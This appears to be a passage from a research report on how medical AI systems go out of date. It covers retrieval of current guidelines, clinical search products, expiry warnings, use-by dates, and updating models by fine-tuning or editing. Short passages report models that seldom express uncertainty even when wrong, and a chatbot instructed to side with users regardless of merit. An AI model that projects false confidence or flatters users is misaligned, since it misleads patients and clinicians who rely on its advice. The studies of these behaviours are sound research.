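Zeng and colleagues used ChronoEvo, their set of 1,709 changed recommendations, to test how well models update medical advice when they have the current guideline to read. They gave each model the old recommendation, its year and the relevant passage from the new guideline, and asked for the updated advice. GPT-5 then graded each answer on whether it reflected the change at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change.

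Suppose a guideline lowers the starting age for a screening test to 45, but only for people with a family history. An answer that gives 45 for everyone includes the new age but leaves out the restriction.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
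| MedGemma 27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models but was still clinically wrong on 8.4% of the changes, even when given the new evidence. Larger models generally did better, but the gap between the first and last columns barely shrank within any family.

The researchers broke the results down by type of change only for Qwen3 4B. Its answers included all of the change in 72.0% of cases where a guideline had removed a recommendation, but in only 41.1% of cases where it had replaced one recommendation with another. These figures are only suggestive, because there were about 75 cases of each type and the differences across all 12 types could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the model repeats old advice more often after some types of change than others.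 It kept outdated content in about 10% of cases where a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it covers, but in only 3.0% of cases where the guideline had added something new. Part of this difference is to be expected, since there is little old advice to keep when a recommendation is new.

The two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 92.3% of the answers reflected the change, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% included the whole change. GPT-5 had graded 57.3% of the same answers as complete, so the final column of the table may be a few percentage points too high.

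Prompting Qwen3 4B to put the new evidence ahead of conflicting older advice helped a little. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that included the whole change stayed at about 59%. The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth using, but it mostly reduces outdated advice and does little for missing details.

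Answers were also more often incomplete when the new recommendation was long. An operator could try splitting long recommendations into separate passages that each keep the relevant conditions about age, dose and risk, but nobody has tested whether that helps here.

Zeng and colleagues also ran Qwen3 4B with only the old recommendation and with no guideline text at all, but they report scores only for the runs with new evidence, so their results don't show how many errors the new text prevented. The closest measure they report compares wording, and in 90.2% of cases the model's answer was closer to the new recommendation than the old recommendation was.

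### Retrieval combined with fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues also tested retrieval on older models, using the scenarios they had built from simulated guideline changes. The scenarios pair each of 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with an outdated version. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the outdated ones, so it tended to agree with whatever the scenario proposed.

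The researchers then let the models search a collection that held only the 195 current recommendations. Each search returned two passages, which included the right one in 92% of cases. All the models that used the search became better at endorsing current advice, but two small models, Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B, became worse at rejecting outdated advice. Among the pairs of contradictory recommendations where Llama 3 8B endorsed at least one, it endorsed both in 45% without retrieval and 70% with it. The most likely reason is that the current and outdated recommendations are worded almost identically, so a weak model treats a passage on the same subject as confirmation.

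They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more probable. Each pair contained one response that endorsed the current advice and one that endorsed the outdated advice. For Llama 3 8B, this training alone reduced the contradictions only from 45% to 43%, but combining it with retrieval reduced them to 26%. For Ministral 8B, the combination reduced them from 34% to 10%. The combination also gave the best overall scores for all three small models that the researchers trained.

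This result is hard to apply to a working system. The researchers trained each model until it got all 195 pairs right, then tested it on scenarios built from the same 195 recommendations. That shows a model can apply advice it has memorised, but not that it will handle next year's revisions. A hospital that relied on this method would have to retrain the model each time a guideline changed, which gives up the main advantage of retrieval. The method makes most sense for a small open-weight model that a clinic runs itself, because the model is weak and the clinic controls the weights.

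### Search tools on real guidelines

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 search tools and repeated TempoMed-Bench, their test on real guideline changes. They used two toolsets: ToolUniverse, which can search PubMed, FDA records and the web, and Biomni, a general research agent for biology and medicine. GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with ToolUniverse and 76.6% with Biomni. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% without tools, 76.9% with ToolUniverse and 79.2% with Biomni. The test had 721 questions, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5's gain with ToolUniverse is the only clear improvement.

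The gain is small for a test that should favour searching. Every question names the guideline and its year, so a model that found and read the document should have got almost everything right, but GPT-5 with ToolUniverse still missed about 15%. These general tools search a huge literature, and much of the shortfall probably comes from the search rather than the model.

A small collection from a single trusted source may do much better. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from NICE guidelines. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, cites the guideline system's results: 99.5% of the answers' content was faithful to the retrieved text, and unsafe responses fell by 67%. But faithfulness only measures whether an answer matches its source. The guideline system's developers downloaded the guidelines on 16 July 2025, so an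 answer can match that copy even after NICE has withdrawn the recommendation.

### Clinical search products

The best-known test of commercial products appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI tool of a widely used clinical reference. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the general models did better on all three parts of the test. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that on licensing-exam questions, Gemini, the best general model, scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools a little over 60%.

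Both companies objected. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study. It argued that the general models had probably seen the answers to the public tests during training, a problem the peer reviewers had also raised. It also alleged a conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

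The third part of the study addresses the complaint about training data. The researchers wrote 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that such ratings favour general models because they write more fluently. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers published only some of the questions.

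None of this shows which system is more up to date. Exam questions mostly test settled medicine, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the 100 real questions focused on advice that had recently changed. A clinical tool could do worse on all three parts and still be the better place to look up a warning from last month. Kim and colleagues argue that testers should check what such tools retrieve and cite, as well as the quality of their answers. A hospital choosing a product could do this by asking each one about 50 recent changes in the hospital's specialties and checking the date of the source behind each answer.

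### Retracted papers in the collection

Retracted papers can enter a collection as easily as old guidelines. Gracia estimates that peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma training collection, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in peS2o mentions the retraction. An operator who builds a medical collection by copying articles in bulk should expect a similar problem.

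Models are little help in spotting these papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly identified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles, so the models had never learned about most of the retractions.

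A database lookup works far better. In Gracia's sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier, OpenAlex, a free index of research, flagged 392. The index may be slower to pick up recent retractions. Operators whose sources include reviews also need to look up the trials in each review.

### Building the collection

The evidence most strongly supports writing an expiry date into the text of any superseded document that stays in the collection. For example, an old label for one of the six hormone products that the FDA revised in February 2026 could open with "This label stopped applying on 12 February 2026", followed by the name of its replacement. If the document is split into passages, each one needs this sentence, because the model doesn't see a date stored only in the database.

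It is simpler to take superseded documents out of the ordinary search, so that the model never sees an old label. An archive is useful for questions about past care, such as whether a 2019 prescription was correct at the time, but it should be a separate search that the user or the system has to choose. Advice that applies only in one country also needs to be marked with that country, since a drug's Australian and American labels can both be current and still disagree.

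Kim and colleagues recommend comparing every retrieval system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search or the collection changes. For outdated advice, the comparison should include questions about both changed and unchanged recommendations. A system that gains ten points on questions about changed recommendations and loses three on the rest could be worse overall, because users ask about unchanged advice far more often.

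### Effect on the harm estimate

The worked example can be used to estimate roughly how much retrieval helps. Without search, the model gave dangerous old advice in about 9,500 of a million answers. Suppose the system searches every time and always finds the current source. GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically wrong on 8.4% of the revisions in ChronoEvo, so 8% is a reasonable upper limit for the chance that it still gives the old advice. This 8% replaces both the 80% for changes after the cutoff and the 15% for earlier ones.

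| Case | Answers with dangerous old advice, per million questions |
|---|---|
| No search | 9,500 |
| Searches every time and always finds the current source | 2,700 |
| Searches for half the questions and always finds the current source | 6,100 |
| Searches every time, but finds only an outdated source for one changed recommendation in ten | 5,500 |

The last row shows the result if the model follows an outdated source nine times out of ten, as GPT-5.5 did with medical advice. The chance of an old answer then doubles to about 16%. Without documents, the chance is 80% for changes made after the model's cutoff and 15% for earlier changes, so the documents still help greatly with the later changes but make the model slightly worse on the earlier ones.

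## Warning users that an answer may have expired

In the worked example, even a system that always found the current source would give dangerous old advice in about 2,700 of every million answers, and a model running offline can't look up current sources at all. An operator can add a warning to answers that may be out of date. General warnings are the easiest to add, but they have little effect on what people do. Warnings that include a date are more useful, but someone has to work out the date and keep it correct.

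### Four kinds of warning

| Warning | Example | Information it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical disclaimer | "This does not replace a doctor's advice" | None | The developer or the operator |
| Stated knowledge cutoff | "This model's training text ends in June 2026" | The cutoff of the exact model version | The developer |
| Dated answer | "From the US label of 9 November 2026, checked on 1 December 2026" | The date of the source and the date of the last check | Whoever maintains the documents |
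| Use-by date | "After 1 March 2027 this app will not answer questions about new diabetes drugs" | A revision rate, the model's cutoff and a tolerated share of overtaken advice | The operator, with a clinician who sets the tolerance |

A general disclaimer contains nothing about time, so it reads the same on the day of a model's release and three years later.

A user who sees a stated cutoff of June 2026 may assume that the model knows everything published before then, but accuracy on ordinary guidelines starts to decline years before the cutoff. To judge whether an answer has expired, the user would also need to know when the advice on their question last changed, and most people who ask a chatbot don't.

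An answer needs to show both when its source was published and when somebody last checked the advice, because an old source can still be current. The 2001 review behind today's rehydration solution looks out of date if the user sees only its year. A recent check date shows that somebody has confirmed the advice still stands.

A use-by date works even if the user ignores it. After that date, the software stops the model from using its weights to answer questions on that topic and sends the user to a current source. This suits a clinic that runs an open-weight model offline, since the software needs only a clock to enforce the date.

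### Whether a model can date its own advice

The simplest approach would be for the model to add the warning itself, but it would have to identify when its advice had changed. Guan and colleagues tested this ability with guidelines that had exactly two versions. They wrote one statement for the old recommendation and one for the new, then asked whether the model agreed with each "according to the most recent guideline on or before" a given year. Asking this for every year from 2000 to 2026 gave 54 answers per guideline change. A model that dated the change correctly would agree with only the old statement until the revision and only the new one from then on.

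GPT-5 switched to the newer advice at the right time in 3.6% of cases and at clearly the wrong time in 5.5%. In 12.7% it supported the newer advice for every year, including years before anyone had issued it. In the other 78.2% its answers followed no consistent pattern. GPT-4.1 switched at the right time in 1.8% of cases, and the three small open-weight models never did.

The percentages fit a sample of 55 changes, so GPT-5's 3.6% would be two cases. The scoring may also have been too strict. If one wrong answer breaks the pattern, a model that is right 98% of the time would get all 54 answers right for only about a third of the changes. The expected pattern also requires the model to accept the old advice for the year 2000, although the oldest guideline in the question set dates from 2001, so a model could fail a case by correctly rejecting advice that nobody had issued yet. A fairer test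 would probably give GPT-5 a higher score, but the score would have to be much higher before an operator could print the model's dates next to medical advice.

A model could also warn users by answering "I don't know". On the main TempoMed-Bench test, GPT-5 chose "I don't know" for 2.5% of the questions and a medically wrong answer for 17.9%, about seven times as many. GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know". GPT-4o chose it for 36.7% of the questions and gave the outdated advice half as often as GPT-5. But most of that reduction came from answering fewer questions, since 14% of the answers GPT-4o did give were still outdated, compared with 17% for GPT-5.

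How often a model abstains also seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose "I don't know" 31.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the 7-billion version, although the larger one presumably knows more medicine.

Training may discourage models from admitting that an answer could be out of date. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers told the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The study also found that people whose ratings are used to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

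Training cannot make a model flag changes that occur after its cutoff. The date in a warning therefore has to come from something outside the model, such as the source document, a list of changes that staff maintain, or a calculation based on revision rates.

### How often models give disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put each of 500 common patient questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as a disclaimer any statement that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

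The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly gave disclaimers on mental health questions (80.7%). It gave them in only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where outdated advice is especially dangerous. The decline therefore removed very little protection against outdated drug advice.

These results are compatible with the study by Reis, in which 97% of answers referred the patient to a professional, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Grok 3, for example, gave no disclaimers in Sharma's study, but 89% of its answers in Reis's study told the patient to see a professional, in some cases urgently. The questions also differed, since Reis kept only those from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet started treatment. Someone already taking a drug whose label has changed may be less likely to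 get a referral.

Neither study counted warnings that advice might be out of date. Both used the developers' APIs, so they also missed any notice that an app displays around the chat. There seems to be no similar count for the models people were using in late 2026.

### What disclaimers change

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the best-known disclaimer in a randomised trial of 186 medical students. Each student was given three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half the students also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

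These students rarely took the advice anyway, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.46 to 2.59, is also wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment outside medicine, with a more precise result. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but they were about as convinced as the others that they had been in the right. The researchers warn that labels like this may offer "a false sense of protection". An operator who surveyed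 users about such a label could wrongly conclude that it was working.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer that encouraged people to verify a model's advice. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first on their own and again after seeing GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes wrong. The disclaimer helped them judge when to follow the advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars. The logic questions contained everything needed to check the advice, but participants could not count the beans hidden inside a jar. A patient reading old advice about a drug is closer to the jar task, because nothing in the answer shows that the label has changed.

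People also doubt advice for reasons unrelated to disclaimers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented health conversations, seven of them with disclaimers. Depending on the conversation, 50% to 89% of participants would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% when there wasn't. The study didn't vary the disclaimer on its own, so it can't isolate the disclaimer's effect. The highest figure came from a conversation in which the chatbot told someone to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is never dangerous. More than three-quarters of participants disagreed that this advice was accurate, so they would probably have wanted a second opinion anyway. But when the chatbot blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration, 36% thought the advice was accurate. Superseded advice is usually at least that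 plausible, since doctors once gave it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They point out that a user has to doubt an answer, check it and act on the result, and a warning can fail at any of these steps. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail did better. In one experiment they review, such descriptions helped people spot errors in three kinds of task.

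For a medical product, this suggests a warning such as "This answer may leave out drug safety warnings issued since June 2026", with a link to the current label. The user then knows what to check, and the link makes checking easier. But there seems to be no published experiment on warnings that advice is out of date, so an operator who adds one should compare what users do with and without it.

### How clinicians respond to alerts

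Prescribing software has shown clinicians warnings for decades. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another or trigger a recorded allergy, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

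Many overrides of drug alerts are reasonable. Clinicians often say that the patient has tolerated the drug before or will be monitored. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals and found that 38% of the recorded reactions were side effects, such as stomach upset, rather than true allergies. By 2013 clinicians were overriding 89.7% of these alerts.

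Clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts may dismiss an important one. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines this problem, alert fatigue, as a declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure, and notes that it can spread to other types.

Removing minor alerts helps only partly. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary care practices that had removed unimportant drug interaction alerts. Doctors still overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts that remained. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and judged 158 inappropriate. Some of those left patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

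A warning on every chatbot answer would be wrong far more often than these alerts. In the worked example without search, about 99 out of 100 such warnings would appear on answers that contain no dangerous out-of-date advice. Users would quickly learn to ignore them.

### Calculating a use-by date

A use-by date has to balance stopping too early, which withholds good answers, against stopping too late. If *r* is the yearly revision rate and *x* is the largest overtaken share the operator will tolerate, rearranging the harm estimate's formula for *C* gives the time in years until the use-by date:

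*t* = −ln(1 − *x*) / *r*

The clock starts at the model's knowledge cutoff, not its release. The table uses the yearly rates from the harm estimate.

| What changes | Yearly rate | 1% overtaken | 5% overtaken | 10% overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 drug recommendation, any revision | 0.76 | 5 days | 25 days | 7 weeks |
| Systematic review, any signal for an update | 0.126 | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
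| Guideline recommendation, any decisive new study | 0.063 | 2 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| New drug, boxed warning or safety withdrawal | 0.025 | 5 months | 25 months | 4 years |
| Guideline recommendation, change of direction | 0.0022 | 4.6 years | 23 years | 48 years |

Suppose a clinic runs an offline assistant on a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026. The assistant answers questions about treatments covered by ordinary guidelines, and the clinic will tolerate 10% of its advice being out of date. At a rate of 0.063 per year, the use-by date is 20 months after the cutoff, around the end of February 2028. The rate comes from only 113 recommendations, so the true interval could be about 14 to 30 months.

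This calculation assumes that the model's advice was fully current at the cutoff, which is too generous. At the same rate, about 47% of recommendations would have changed at least once in the ten years before the cutoff. If the model still gives the old version of 15% of those, as GPT-5 did on TempoMed-Bench, about 7% of its advice is outdated from the start. Calling that starting share *s*, the formula becomes:

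*t* = ln((1 − *s*) / (1 − *x*)) / *r*

With *s* at 7% and *x* at 10%, the clinic has about six months instead of 20, so the assistant's use-by date falls in early January 2027. With a tolerance of 5%, the assistant would be past that date before installation. A newer model may well start with a smaller outdated share than GPT-5 did, and the clinic can measure this share with its own closed-book test.

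The tolerance should depend on how much harm the old advice can do. A clinic might accept 10% for revisions of every kind but only 1% for boxed warnings and withdrawals of new drugs. If this model's knowledge of new drugs had been perfect at the cutoff, the 1% limit would give a use-by date of 24 November 2026. But in the worked example, about 1% of its advice on new drugs was already outdated at the cutoff, so the assistant should never answer questions about the safety of new drugs from its weights alone.

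If a medical society has announced a new edition of a guideline for March, March is a better use-by date than any the formula gives. When staff learn of a change that makes the old answers dangerous, they should stop those answers that day, whatever use-by date is in the software.

### Objections to warnings

When a chatbot warns that an answer may be out of date, users have to do work that the operator could do better. A patient has to find the current recommendation, decide which official body counts and compare its advice with the chatbot's. One pharmacist could do this once for everybody who asks about a drug. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial in which people who used chatbots to assess medical scenarios did no better than people without them, and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models alone named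 one in 94.9% of cases, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Those models are no longer current, but the gap came largely from how people used them, so asking users to check dates as well seems optimistic.

A disclaimer may not protect the operator legally either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A medical case could turn out differently, but an operator shouldn't rely on a disclaimer for legal protection.

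Precise warnings, shown only to users whose advice has changed, require a list of the changes. An operator with that list could usually give the model the new recommendation instead, which helps the user more than a warning. Precise warnings are still useful where the operator can't yet supply the correction, for example while a clinician checks how a new boxed warning affects existing patients. They also make sense where official bodies disagree and the user needs to know whose advice the answer follows.

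A use-by date avoids relying on the user, but it withholds good advice along with the bad. If the tolerance is 10% outdated answers, the product stops answering on a topic while nine in ten of its answers are still current. Some of the people it turns away have no doctor to ask, and they may guess or find worse advice. The case for stopping is strong when the old advice could cause serious injury and the user can easily reach a current label or a pharmacist. For mild changes, such as a slightly different interval between check-ups, it is better to keep answering until the next update and show the date of the source.

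## Choosing how often to update and checking each update

Once a use-by date passes, the operator has to update the system or keep it from answering questions on that topic. The operator can replace the whole model, change the current model's weights, update the documents the model reads, or keep a short list of urgent safety changes that the software adds to the prompt. The times in the table are rough estimates.

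| What changes | Main cost | Time until users benefit | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Testing | Months after the knowledge cutoff | Still gives some superseded advice from before the cutoff, and may do worse on unrelated questions |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Computing time and testing | Days | Recites new facts but seldom uses them, and loses other abilities |
| Weights, by editing single facts | Testing | Hours | New answer depends on how the user words the question, and damage builds up |
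| Document collection | Staff time | Days | Search misses the new version or returns the old one |
| Urgent list | A pharmacist's time | Hours | Software doesn't recognise a relevant question |

### How old a model's knowledge is on average

Suppose an operator starts using each new model six months after its knowledge cutoff and replaces it once a year. The model's knowledge age is six months on its first day and 18 months on its last, so the average is 12 months. In general:

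average knowledge age = release lag + half the update interval

The release lag is the time from the knowledge cutoff to the day users get the model, so it includes the operator's testing. If the operator replaces the model every six months instead, the knowledge age ranges from six to 12 months and the average falls to nine.

Those three months make little difference for most guidelines. At the rate from the Spanish study, 0.063 a year, the share of recommendations that are out of date falls from about 6% to 5%. For drug recommendations with a median life of 335 days, as in the COVID-19 guidelines, it falls from about 53% to 43%. No replacement schedule is enough for topics that change this fast, because even if an operator could switch models every day, the six-month lag would leave nearly a third of such recommendations out of date.

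Replacing the model more often also has a modest effect on harm. In the worked example without search, replacing it every six months instead of every year would reduce dangerous old answers from about 7,700 to about 6,800 per million questions, a drop of around 12%.

Shortening the lag between a model's training cutoff and its deployment by one month lowers the average age of its knowledge as much as shortening the interval between updates by two months. Claude Fable 5.1 came out two months after its stated cutoff, so if a similar model were deployed six months after its cutoff, the operator would account for four months of the lag. If the operator of such a model tests each update in four weeks and updates once a year, the model's knowledge is nine months old on average. Taking four months to test and updating twice a year gives the same average but requires twice as many full tests.

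The formula also works for documents. If staff compare the collection with the official sources once a month and load changes immediately, the average delay is about 15 days, and about 3% of those fast-moving drug recommendations would be out of date. Weekly checks would bring that below 1%. The publisher's own delay adds to these delays. NICE, for example, took 29 days on average to issue a change.

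### Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. An operator could turn this month's guideline changes into questions and answers and train the model until it answers them correctly. Recent studies have found that models can learn new facts this way but can usually make only limited use of them.

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of updating a model on 283 cancer treatment comparisons from 2025 onwards, supplied in 48 weekly batches. An update might state that one chemotherapy combination works less well than another for colon cancer. The researchers then asked the model the original question, a reworded version, and a version with the two treatments in reverse order. They also asked for an open comparison and a treatment recommendation.

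The fine-tuning methods raised scores by an average of 49 percentage points on the original question, 36 on the reworded one and 19 on the reversed one. They brought almost no improvement on open comparisons or treatment recommendations, which are closest to what a patient or doctor would ask. After later batches of updates, scores on earlier updates had dropped by 20 to 30 points.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a similar gap with biomedical facts. Their models recalled about 99% of the facts they had learned, but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of questions that required combining two of them. For example, a model might learn which gene is active in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, then fail to say which drug targets a gene active in the embryo. Accuracy rose to between 32% and 54%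 when the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the first item from one layer to another, so the model had stored the facts but was not using them in its reasoning.

After an update, a model could learn that a drug is now contraindicated in kidney disease and still recommend a combination pill that contains it. An operator who tests the model only on the sentences used in training would miss the error. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model can produce a new fact when asked in one form and fail when asked in another.

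Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new facts. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) trained three small models on questions and short answers about recent documents. The accuracy of one model, SmolLM3-3B, rose by 21 percentage points on the new biomedical questions, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 71% to 9%. Across the models, the typical answer on that test shrank from 190 words to 20 because the training answers were short. A medical answer shortened this much would probably lose its caveats.

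Scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, barely changed, so an operator who checked the updated model only with multiple-choice questions would have seen nothing wrong. Shi and colleagues largely solved the problem by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, then training the updated model to keep giving similar answers. The average loss on five general tests fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned roughly as many new facts as before. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that replaying text the model itself generated greatly reduces forgetting, provided the model is large enough to hold both old and new material, though most of its experiments used tiny models.

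Repeated updates make forgetting worse. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ten biomedical tasks, one after another. With plain fine-tuning, its final average accuracy was between 19% and 36%, depending on the order of the tasks, compared with about 76% for a model trained on all ten together. Adding a small separate set of weights for each task kept accuracy at about 72%. Mixing in examples from earlier tasks gave about 60%, but such replay methods took roughly four to nine times as much computing as plain fine-tuning. These were tasks such as classifying articles, so the study measures lost skills better than lost facts.

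The wording of the training material matters too. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of question to teach a four-billion-parameter model the current US cancer guidelines. The best kind presented several similar patients with one shared list of possible answers, so the model had to tell the cases apart. It raised accuracy on a cancer staging test from 57.6% to 64.8% and slightly improved the model's score on realistic chats with clinicians. This is the most encouraging result for fine-tuning here, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% on the same staging test without any update, so an operator with a small model may gain more by switching to a better one.

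A common weakness of these studies is their small models, which had at most eight billion parameters. Nobody seems to have run similar tests on a leading 2026 model, and customers of closed models usually can't retrain them freely anyway. Fine-tuning is easiest to justify for a clinic that runs its own small model, and even then mainly as an addition to retrieval, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The training material can be small. For example, *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes training on all 178 official Brazilian clinical guidelines, which total about 27 million characters.

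### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to one question without retraining the whole model. Some methods calculate a small adjustment to selected weights. Others store the new fact separately from the model and use it when a matching question arrives. Knowledge editing seems ideal for an operator with one urgent correction.

Edits to a model's medical knowledge often fail. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, took exam questions that three small models had answered wrongly and tried to edit in the right answers. Most methods corrected fewer than half, although the same methods had scored over 90% on general facts. Editing in a written explanation along with the answer improved results by up to 11.3 points. But after 100 edits with one of the more stable methods, the models' accuracy on other medical questions dropped by 9 to 28 points. An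 older method, MEMIT, left two of the three models producing gibberish.

An edit may also appear to work without fully replacing the old fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that edited models often gave the new answer to an open question but chose the old one when both appeared as options. Repeated edits to the same fact left traces that made later changes harder to reverse. That would be a problem for advice like the US childhood vaccine schedule, which officials changed and a court then restored. Real updates also tend to affect several related facts at once, while most medical editing methods handle one at a time (*MedREK*, 2025).

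The most serious finding for operators is that editing a model to fix old advice could make it worse at reading the retrieved documents meant to keep it current. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a seven-billion-parameter model, then asked about facts he had not edited. With one cautious method, the model's score on a general multiple-choice test did not change. But when a search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one together, accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Real searches rarely return such a bad mixture, so the drop in practice would probably be smaller.

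Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and method he tested fell to chance on the multiple-choice test after 1,000 edits, even though every edit still passed the standard editing tests. Because such failures are hard to detect and better options exist, it is difficult to justify editing the weights of a medical model in use.

### An urgent list in front of the model

The urgent list is a simpler way to correct advice quickly. Each entry names a drug or condition and gives the old advice, the new advice, the source, the date and the country. When a question mentions that drug or condition, the software adds the entry to the prompt before the model answers.

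The evidence for this approach is indirect but fairly good. When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence in the prompt, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, including the treatment recommendations that fine-tuning had failed to improve. The automatic search methods in the same study gained at most 11 points, largely because they often missed the right document. The best-known method included that document in its top three results only about 40% of the time. A person who writes a list of 50 entries can make sure that it includes the right text.

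The weak point is matching a question to its stored update. Two of the methods in that study, GRACE and IKE, looked up a stored update when a question resembled the original. They gained 46 and 51 points on the original question but almost nothing on a reworded one. The list should therefore match names rather than whole questions, including brand names, generic names and common misspellings.

Name matching misses patients who don't name the drug. Someone who writes "my weekly diabetes injection" and mentions blurred vision in one eye needs the NAION warning as much as someone who types "Ozempic". An app that stores the user's medicines can also check that list. The software can also search the model's draft answer, since a question about treatments for hot flushes may lead the model to mention a product whose label has just changed. There seems to be no published test of either method, so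 an operator should measure how often each one works.

Even strong models sometimes get a revised recommendation wrong when given the correct text. For changes that could kill or permanently injure someone, it is safer to show the pharmacist's sentence word for word above the model's answer. The list of these changes has to stay short to avoid alert fatigue. Staff can remove an entry once the current model answers the matching test questions correctly without it.

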